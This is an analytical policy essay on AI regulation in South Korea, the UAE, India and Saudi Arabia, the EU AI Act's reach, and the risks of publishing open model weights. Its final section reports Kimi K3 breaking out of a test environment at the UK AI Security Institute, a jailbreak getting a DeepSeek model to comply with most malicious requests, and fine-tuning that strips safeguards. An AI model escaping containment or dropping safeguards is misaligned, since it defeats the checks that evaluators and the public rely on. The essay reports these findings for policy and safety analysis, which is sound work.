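The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of rules on general-purpose AI outside the two leading powers. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the UAE, India and South Korea but not Saudi Arabia. The researchers looked for rules in four areas:

- **Systemic risk assessment:** does anyone have to look for risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause a disaster?
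- **Evaluation and verification:** does anyone have to test a model, or check what others claim about it?
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** which uses or capabilities are illegal, and who would notice a breach?
- **Serious incident reporting:** does anyone have to tell an authority after serious harm?

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 the team searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI (or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with a risk specific to it. They recorded each relevant section as a "provision", noting who had the duty, how binding it was and the consequences of ignoring it. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded that too. A language model proposed many of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Nobody on the team read Korean or Arabic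 well, so they used machine translation for those texts and asked outside experts to check the results.

The final sample contains 101 documents and 382 provisions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have rules in at least three of the four areas, but only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

The rules on testing are especially weak. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding. Ninety let the party under evaluation conduct the evaluation itself, and most name a kind of test without defining what counts as failure. Only three provisions on incident reporting, two from the EU and one from Brazil's courts, set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

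Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. They contradict this in their chapter on evaluation, where they count Article 30 of South Korea's Act as a binding duty that applies to developers. On either account, South Korea comes closer to imposing such a duty than any other jurisdiction outside the EU.

| State | Provisions | In binding law | What the binding provisions cover |
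|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 32 | 2 | Commercial use of AI on personal data in one Dubai free zone |
| India | 20 | 1 | Reports by online platforms about certain criminal content |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | Mainly risk assessment and risk management by AI businesses |
| Saudi Arabia | Not in the sample | | |

The state with the fewest provisions has the most binding ones. The number of provisions measures how much a government has written, so the UAE's 32 are a poor guide to what an Emirati developer must do. The researchers read only civilian texts and did not study whether anyone obeys them.

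### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*), and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the world's first fully implemented set of AI rules for all sectors. The EU passed its AI Act earlier but is phasing it in.

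The Korean Act regulates three kinds of AI. "High-impact" AI is any system used in sensitive areas, including drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The second kind is generative AI, and its providers must tell people when they are using it. The third, "high-performance" AI, is the Korean equivalent of a frontier model.

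A system counts as high-performance only if it was trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk serious enough to significantly affect people's safety or fundamental rights. The training threshold comes from a government decree that fills in the details of the Act. The science ministry published a draft in September 2025 after more than seventy rounds of consultation, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

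The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, and run a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, as ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* explains. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists measures to protect users among the company's duties. Neither the Act nor the decree names biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control as risks to assess. They also create no channel for reporting serious AI incidents to the government, although in August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice that might add one. Guidelines with checklists and forms rank below the decree and the notices and are not binding, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

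The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A company can incur it by failing to tell users that AI is in use, by failing to appoint a local representative if it is foreign, or by disobeying a ministry order to stop or take corrective action, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The ministry would therefore have to investigate a developer that skips its risk assessment, and order it to comply, before it could fine it. An order to suspend a service could cost a company far more than the fine, but a company willing to defy the order would risk only the fine.

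The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it generally won't investigate or fine anyone. The US International Trade Administration lists exceptions for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The period will last until at least January 2027, and officials may extend it, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. In IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critic quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

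No Korean model is likely to meet the first condition. According to the outside estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no developer in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the end of July 2026. The chips that the government lends to the contest teams would need about three and a half years to perform that many. For now, the frontier part of the law can apply only to foreign developers, mostly American ones, that offer their models in South Korea.

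The threshold may have been set high deliberately. The science ministry runs the contest, supplies the chips, drafted the decree and enforces the Act. A lower threshold would have given it the job of investigating the companies it is paying to catch up with American developers. There is a fair argument for exempting weaker models, since the strongest ones are likely to be the most dangerous. But a threshold fixed at a number of operations becomes less useful as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

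### India and the Gulf

In November 2025, India's government published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee that its information technology ministry had appointed. The guidelines conclude that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage" because existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many of the risks. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and their general approach is to have the authorities for each sector regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

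For developers, the committee recommends voluntary commitments, transparency reports and ways for the public to complain. It wants a national database of AI incidents, with no penalties for the companies that report them. Companies may well report more without penalties, as airlines do under similar schemes, but those with the worst incidents can still choose not to report them. The committee suggests that regulators could make some basic measures compulsory as the industry matures, and it allows for new laws in the long term.

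The weakest part of this plan is the proposed risk framework, which the committee wants to base on empirical evidence of harm. That works for fraud and deepfakes, which happen every day, but if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, evidence of harm would come only after an attack. Technology policy researcher Amber Sinha is harsher about the whole document, arguing in *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* that it mostly gave the government a framework to show at its February summit.

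India's one binding provision is in its 2026 rules for online platforms. A platform that carries AI-generated material connected with certain offences must report it or lose its legal protection for what users post. Sarvam could train and release a dangerous model without breaking this rule.

The Emirati texts are more ambitious but almost as easy to ignore. Schwab and colleagues found that few jurisdictions try to prohibit loss of control over AI, and that nearly three quarters of the prohibitions they found come from the UAE. The country's ethics principles, for example, rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. But the principles are only advice, with no test or penalty attached. The UAE does not require anyone to report serious AI incidents.

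The UAE's two binding provisions on AI apply only in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection rules. Under guidance issued in February 2026, the central bank expects banks to arrange an outside cybersecurity review of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not binding, but a bank that ignores its supervisor can lose its licence. MBZUAI might therefore have to answer questions about K2 Horizon if an Emirati bank wanted to use it, but it would not have to do so before releasing the model to everyone else.

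Of the 31 specialist AI bodies in the study, only four have enforcement powers, and two of those are Emirati: the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in Abu Dhabi and a federal authority for AI and data that the government set up in June 2026. So far, these two have no binding rules about models to enforce. Most countries in the sample have institutes that can test models but can't act on the results.

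Saudi Arabia has no known law that requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 the FII Institute (2026), the Saudi non-profit behind Riyadh's annual investment conference, published an article questioning whether Europe had been right to race to regulate AI first.

Both Gulf governments can still give orders to the developers they own, but ministers can withdraw an order at any time, and outsiders may never learn that it existed. These orders also do not apply to foreign companies that offer models in either country. Neither government has published an order about severe risks.

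### How EU law reaches Abu Dhabi and Seoul

*The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gmeiner, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. If SK Telecom sells access to A.X K2 in Germany, it has to comply, even though Korean law requires little of it. The Act also covers free models if the developer supplies them as part of a commercial activity. MBZUAI might argue that a university publishing research isn't engaged in commercial activity, although its licence lets others use most of K2 Horizon commercially.

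The duties come in two tiers. Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

The higher tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the line. A developer in this tier has to:

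1. notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
2. evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
3. assess and reduce risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control
4. report serious incidents without undue delay

MBZUAI's models are below the line but not by much. The largest K2 Horizon took about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the densest about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so a successor with two and a half times as much training as the densest would reach it. A Korean team could reach it even sooner. On the government's thousand chips, at the speed assumed earlier, it would take

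10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or about four months. Finalists that also used their own chips may have passed it already. A Korean company could therefore owe Brussels an adversarial test of a model that its own government doesn't regulate as high-performance.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers risk assessment, testing and incident reporting, and commits signatories not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable. A developer in Abu Dhabi can decline to sign and show compliance another way. Signing does not guarantee that the AI Office will be satisfied, because under the Act only official technical standards give a formal presumption of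 compliance, and nobody has finished one for these models.

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and order changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). As a last resort, it can have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

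The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The package postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later, but kept the duties for general-purpose models. It also put the AI Office in sole charge of products that a company builds on its own model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If Samsung sold an assistant based on its own model, it would mostly deal with one regulator instead of up to twenty-seven. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented.

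The Commission is not known to have fined any model developer in the first four months. Limited staffing is one reason to expect enforcement to start slowly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the research group Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small office will probably begin with the American companies whose models most Europeans use.

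The fines also work better against companies than against state institutions. MBZUAI has little commercial turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, which Abu Dhabi could easily pay. Losing the European market would matter more to Samsung or SK Telecom than to a university that wants readers and prestige.

### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members and is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Israel and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

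Eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate the text. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich countries, with none from Africa, South Asia or mainland East Asia. None of the four states took part, and none is known to have signed since.

Joining the treaty would change little for a country's AI developers. Governments that join have to manage the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the treaty sets no special duties for powerful models and doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. It also doesn't cover national defence. Schwab and colleagues excluded it from their count because the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed it took on no duty specific to general-purpose AI.

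### Does any of this change what developers do?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht says middle powers should stop trying to regulate how others develop frontier models. He admits that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is well made, but objects on political grounds. If a rule becomes a real burden, he argues, an American developer will ask its government for help, and the EU will back down to avoid retaliation. He thinks European privacy law spread around the world because specialists settled the details before most politicians were paying attention, and that this can't happen again now that every government cares about AI.

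He also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents of AI safety can dismiss it as a European import, and safety advocates in middle powers lose influence at home when they ask their governments to use their limited leverage on a global cause. He would rather they worked on defences against misuse, the economic effects of AI and preventing conflict.

Another criticism is that companies can comply with EU rules without changing their models. J. Christoph, whose 2026 article Schwab and colleagues discuss, compares the AI Act with the EU's privacy law. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with that law and had no reason to keep a second, weaker system for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere, so a developer can write full risk assessments for Europe and disclose much less in India. By contrast, M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA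 Program, a research group, had argued in October 2025 that signatories to the Code of Practice will use the European version of their models everywhere, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

Both are right about some of the duties. A developer can limit its summary of training data to Europe. Adversarial testing is harder to confine, because if a developer finds that its model can help make a virus, that finding applies wherever the model is used. If it retrains the model to refuse, users everywhere get the safer version. But if it filters requests on its servers instead, it can apply the filter in France and not in Kenya. A developer can't do this with open weights, since everyone downloads the same file.

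Leicht's objection and Christoph's are also hard to reconcile. Leicht says developers can't make separate products for Europe, so European law would affect how they build their models, and he expects Washington to resist it for that reason. If Christoph is right that compliance is mostly paperwork, American companies have less reason to ask Washington for help, and the law may survive because it does little.

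Leicht has better evidence on whether other countries will copy the EU. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that the Act has inspired few similar laws elsewhere. Peru has passed some, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. According to Park, South Korea started close to the European model and then moved away from it. Most middle powers have already done what Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues point out that the great majority of these countries' rules concern how people use AI in government, banks and online platforms.

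His argument is much weaker when a government regulates its own developers. South Korea doesn't need leverage over Washington to make SK Telecom test a model, and the UAE can instruct a university it funds. The argument is also weaker for EU rules on Emirati and Korean companies, because the American government has little reason to defend those companies. G42 could become an exception if it becomes an American company in 2027.

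The change would be fairly simple for South Korea because its threshold is in a decree, which the government could amend to match the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> without a new Act. The government would also have to relax the condition about state-of-the-art technology, because most Korean models would probably still fail to meet it. Korean developers that sell in Europe would then face much the same threshold in both places.

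## Can a state release a model's weights and still control it?

A testing requirement is most useful if it applies before the developer publishes a model's weights. If testers find afterwards that the model gives accurate advice on making a virus, the developer can fix the next version, but people will keep using the copies they already have. A government that owns or funds a developer can therefore decide whether and when to publish a model, but has very little control over it afterwards. The Emirati, South Korean and Swiss programmes have all published models anyway, partly for good reasons.

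### What changes at release

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can see how people use it. It can also filter requests, close accounts, replace the model or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. People who download the weights run the model on their own machines, and the developer doesn't know who they are or what they ask. The developer can remove the file from Hugging Face, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that these models have "no undo button". Anyone with the weights can also train away the safeguards, usually for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make.

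Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. This matters for national models because their developers want people to adapt them. A health ministry that retrains a K2 model on its own leaflets may end up with a less cautious model than the one MBZUAI tested.

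Hardware requirements make misuse somewhat harder. Solicitors Journal (2026) points out that frontier models usually need data-centre equipment, which few criminals own. But criminals can rent this equipment, and the smaller national models need much less of it. MBZUAI's K2 Think V2, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters, takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it fits in the memory of a single Nvidia B200.

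### Why do they publish anyway?

A developer that trails the leaders can't charge much for its model, but it can attract users by giving it away. Alibaba has done this with its Qwen models. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, people have downloaded them more than a billion times, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face start from one of them. No state programme has come close to that, but the Emirati and Korean developers clearly want similar reach.

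Releasing open models can also bring a state prestige. When MBZUAI launched the first K2 Think in September 2025, the Khaleej Times article *K2 Think* placed the UAE alongside the United States and China as one of the few countries offering open reasoning models. According to OhmyNews, Hugging Face praised South Korea's national contest as a good example of state-led open-source policy and offered to help promote the country as an alternative to the United States and China.

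Switzerland and India focused more on who can use the models. The Swiss institutes trained Apertus on text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. Martin Jaggi of EPFL, the institute in Lausanne, presented it as a blueprint for others to build a trustworthy and sovereign model. India made wider access the main subject of its summit and got support for open-source AI into the New Delhi Declaration. An article in Just Security argues that most governments and universities will never be able to train a frontier model, so they will take open ones and adapt them to local languages and laws.

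Recruitment is probably also a reason to release weights, though governments talk about it less. Many researchers want to publish their work, and the leading American companies now publish little about how they train their best models. MBZUAI, which is in a country that ranks low for AI talent, can offer researchers the freedom to publish.

The June suspension strengthened another argument for open weights, that nobody can take away a downloaded model. Running a model domestically also keeps users' questions private. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that a national oil company sending trading questions to a foreign AI service reveals its production forecasts and hedging plans.

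This last benefit depends on the state giving up control. If the UAE kept the power to withdraw a K2 model from a criminal group, it couldn't assure a ministry in Kenya that nobody would ever withdraw the model.

### What the state still holds

A government that publishes a model's weights still has some influence, mostly over the next model or its own use of the published one.

| What the state holds | What it can do | How enforceable is it? |
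|---|---|---|
| Unreleased versions | Keep the strongest model on its own servers | Fully, unless someone leaks or steals the weights |
| Timing | Delay publication until tests are complete | Fully, but only once for each model |
| Training data | Withhold what others would need to rebuild the model | Fully, until the developer publishes it, as MBZUAI did |
| Chips | Refuse computing power for the next version | Strongly over a developer that relies on state chips; not at all over users |
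| Procurement | Make ministries and contractors run an approved version with filters | Strongly within the public sector |
| Licence terms | Forbid certain uses | Moderately against known companies; hardly at all against criminals or foreign armies |

Licence terms are the weakest of the table's controls on a published model. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway, as Özcan and colleagues recount. A developer can sue a company it can identify if a court will hear the case, but it cannot detect a breach on a private server. A licence is still useful with a bank or a hospital, whose lawyers will read it.

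Procurement gives a state some control over a model after its weights are released, because governments are likely to be among the largest users of national models. A health ministry, for example, can require a particular version with a filter and a log of requests, and stop paying a contractor who removes the filter. This provides most of the advantages of a hosted model, but only for government use, which is probably not the use that causes concern.

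Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint for a state programme. South Korea's science ministry can't recall SK Telecom's A.X K2, but the company still wants the ministry's B200 chips for the model's successor.

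### Whose model is it?

State programmes also use weights that other developers have published. MBZUAI built the first K2 Think on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, explain that they wanted a base model that nobody had yet tuned for reasoning, so that they could see what their own methods added. The work had several stages:

1. They trained the model on worked solutions from a public dataset. It then solved about 79% of the problems from a well-known mathematics competition at the first attempt.
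2. They gave it nearly 92,000 problems with answers that a computer could check, and rewarded correct ones.
3. They added two steps for when someone uses the system. A second model first drafts a plan, K2 Think writes three answers, and another model picks the best.
4. They put the system online using chips from Cerebras, which made it about ten times faster than an ordinary cloud service.

Alibaba had done most of the computing before any of this began. It trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb used earlier the base model took up to

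6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (18 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

That is more than MBZUAI later spent on its largest K2 Horizon model, and Alibaba gave its own model away. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to MBZUAI, an Emirati university, turning Alibaba's model into a national showpiece. Alibaba could not stop this, and the UAE will have no more control over what others make from K2.

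MBZUAI replaced the Chinese base model within months, releasing K2 Think V2 in January 2026 on a base it had trained itself. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes the result as "fully sovereign", on the grounds that the university controlled every stage from the first training run and used only data it had curated. The university did not create all of that data, since some of the science questions came from Nemotron, a dataset published by Nvidia. MBZUAI (2026) also called the launch, in which Cerebras was a partner, a milestone for the country's "technological sovereignty", but "sovereign" here describes where the weights came from and doesn't cover the hardware.

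In South Korea, the same question decided who stayed in the national contest. The science ministry had asked for models that teams designed and trained themselves, and had ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign ones. Around the turn of the year, developers noticed that Naver Cloud's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the rest of the model can process, was nearly identical to one in Alibaba's models. Naver's audio components also drew on OpenAI technology, according to Digital Watch's *AI sovereignty test in South Korea reaches a critical phase*. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports Naver's reply that the encoder was a compatible tool it could swap for its own.

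The ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January 2026. Digital Today reports that Naver had passed the benchmarks but failed on independence. The ministry accepted that everyone uses open-source software but said that an independent model's weights must be trained from scratch. Two other teams faced accusations but were not eliminated. A rival's chief executive suggested that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, then apologised after Upstage held a public verification. Digital Today reports that critics also found similarities between SK Telecom's earlier A.X K1 and a DeepSeek model, which SK Telecom attributed to the code for running the model.

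Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University disagrees with the ministry's test. He told Digital Today that a developer need not build everything from scratch if it has the legal right and the practical ability to modify and operate the model independently. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University defended the decision because the government wants to use these models in critical national infrastructure.

Each professor is right about part of what sovereign AI means, since a state needs to be able to run its models and to develop new ones. Naver could have run its copy of the encoder forever, and MBZUAI its copy of Qwen2.5, but neither could count on getting the next version. In November 2026, Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A developer that had only adapted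 Qwen would now have to find another supplier or learn to train a base model. The ministry's test is therefore reasonable for developers it funds to learn that skill. It would be excessive for a hospital choosing a chatbot, and it was arguably harsh on Naver, which had borrowed one replaceable part.

Borrowed weights can also contain hidden faults. ORF Middle East (2026) argues that users of open weights depend on the model itself instead of its supplier, because the training data and methods usually stay secret and a licence does not protect against a possible backdoor. K2 and Apertus are easier to inspect than most Chinese releases because their training data is public, and K2 Horizon's checkpoints also help researchers check its origins.

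Independence did not guarantee success in the Korean contest. Motif, which took part in the second round after Naver's exit, was the team the ministry dropped in August, even though it had developed its own architecture, training software and low-level chip code.

### How the law treats published weights

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

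The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so an open model of that kind has the same testing and reporting duties as a closed one. MBZUAI may therefore benefit from the exemption for K2 Horizon but lose it for its next flagship if that model crosses the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations.

The AI Office's strongest sanction, withdrawal from the EU market, works badly on published weights. Hugging Face would presumably take down the file, but copies already downloaded in the EU would keep working. The EU's Code of Practice accepts that developers will struggle to monitor misuse of open weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

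American export rules place almost no restrictions on published weights. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that this control excluded any model whose developer had published the weights.

According to The National Law Review, the rule also left uncontrolled any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open one, so each larger open release would have raised the limit for everyone. A Chinese company could in principle have loosened American export controls by publishing a very large model on Hugging Face. A company could also adapt an open model and keep the result closed without a licence, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open model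 had used, whichever was higher. Training the largest K2 Horizon model from start to finish took about a tenth of the first figure.

BIS never enforced that rule, but the Commerce Department found another way to control closed models. Its June order to Anthropic treated giving a foreigner access to a hosted model as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this treatment novel. Washington could therefore cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 within hours, but it has no comparable way to cut off someone running a downloaded model.

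The Trump administration has continued this pattern in its voluntary safety reviews of frontier models, which reportedly exempt American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea, but argues that this is very different from excusing their developers from reducing risks. That seems right, because the case for reviewing a model before release is stronger if the developer can't correct it later.

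China may soon have the most detailed rules on exporting weights. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed licences for exports of core model technology, including weights and important checkpoints. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any of which would be enough:

- at least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached
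- at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached, including Kimi K3
- a place in the world's top ten on a recognised ranking of performance, usage, safety or some other measure

The draft does not cover technology that is already public. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a ministry spokesperson also promised automatic licences for open-source development, so that exports could go ahead once the developer had registered them. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the plan as a proposal on 3 December. But one part, the requirement that companies register before they license listed technology abroad, took effect at once. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned in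 November that companies could not yet rely on the promised automatic licences.

ChinaTalk points out that, under the draft, a developer with a very large model can escape the licence requirement by publishing the model before the rules are final. An exemption meant to protect open science could therefore encourage companies to skip a few months of testing.

Middle powers that rely on another state's open-weight models can keep the versions they have downloaded but could lose access to later ones. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes this uncertainty for Indian businesses that rely on DeepSeek and Qwen, since Beijing could delay or refuse licences for new versions.

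### How much danger do open weights add?

Open models are months behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. More recent official tests suggest a gap near the shorter end of that range. CAISI, the American government's testing body, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model from about six months earlier, according to The National Law Review.

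These numbers can be used to estimate roughly when open models will gain dangerous skills. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. With a lag of six to eight months, an open model of similar strength would appear between October and December. This particular skill may not follow the average lag, and Chinese developers have begun to withhold some of it. But a government that considers a closed model too dangerous to sell has perhaps half a year to prepare for the release of a comparable open model.

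Official evaluations have also found weak safeguards in some of the strongest open models. In 2025, CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Ding and Anderson also report that the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

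MBZUAI is unusual among the national developers for publishing safety results. Before releasing K2 Think V2, it tested the model on harmful requests and tried to manipulate it. The model refused 89.5% of requests to write code for exploiting software flaws. MBZUAI published the weights even though it had rated the risk "Critical" in the area covering privacy, personal data and physical safety, where the model responded safely 83% of the time.

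Refusal rates are the wrong measure for an open release because they describe the model as it leaves the university, and users can change it afterwards. A better test is to remove the safeguards before release and see what the model can then do. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss, training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version was still less capable in these areas than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level, and OpenAI went ahead with the release of gpt-oss.

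Researchers are also looking for safeguards that survive further training. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out material relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted learning the missing knowledge when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example from a search engine. The models were small, and it is unclear how well the result holds for much larger ones.

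Some Chinese companies now do something similar for cyberattacks. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no current method removes the risk completely. Removing the risk is probably harder for hacking than for biology, because a model that can find and repair a flaw in a program already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

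People who defend open release accept most of these findings but, like the sceptics about K2 Horizon, argue that one more model adds little while stronger ones are free, and that withholding it would mainly send its users to a Chinese model. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, adds that people defending against attacks need AI too, and that a healthy mix of open and closed models spreads defensive tools widely. A small hospital that can't join a vetted programme like Project Glasswing can still run an open model on its own network. According to Solicitors Journal, the United States tried a similar control in the 1990s when it restricted exports of strong encryption, but gave up once people everywhere could get it free.

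Their critics reply that every developer could use this comparison to excuse its release. If each developer measures its model against the strongest one already available, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model without anyone having taken a large one. Özcan and colleagues also warn against taking comfort from the lack of a catastrophe so far, since the first clear evidence of danger might come after people had downloaded the model that caused it. National models may also add risks of their own. A fraudster who targets pensioners in Abu Dhabi would gain little from Kimi K3's ability in mathematics but a lot from a model fluent in Emirati Arabic, which is what a national developer tries to build.

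For K2 Horizon and A.X K2, the defenders of open release have the better case on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The fraud argument already applies to both models, though police and banks can fight fraud after it happens. Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of its newest flagship model private is an early sign that the defenders' case could weaken.

### What could a government order tomorrow?

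Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which the developer must show more evidence of safety before giving more people more access. A state that owns the developer could require this through a few instructions to it, without passing a law.

Before publishing a model's weights, a state could test a version with the safeguards removed. The UAE could immediately require this of MBZUAI and the Technology Innovation Institute. It has no public institute to do the testing, but it could hire outside evaluators or ask Singapore's institute for help. It could use G42's existing thresholds for biology and cyberattacks to define a failure. Saudi Arabia could require the same of Humain, which its sovereign fund launched.

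A government could also stage the release. The developer would offer the model on its own servers for a few months, give selected researchers the weights under contract, and publish them if nothing alarming turned up. This would catch problems that short tests miss, and a promised publication date would preserve some of the assurance that users want. However, the developer would lose some prestige, because open models are quickly overtaken. A three-month delay would have taken up most of K2 Horizon's time near the top. The delay is easier to justify for a flagship than for a small dialect model, which could be released as soon as it passed its tests.

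India and South Korea would have to work through contracts, because private companies develop most of their models. India could attach testing conditions to the chips in its shared pool. South Korea has a better opportunity to set conditions. Its science ministry will choose two finalists in the existing contest in February 2027 and plans to start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

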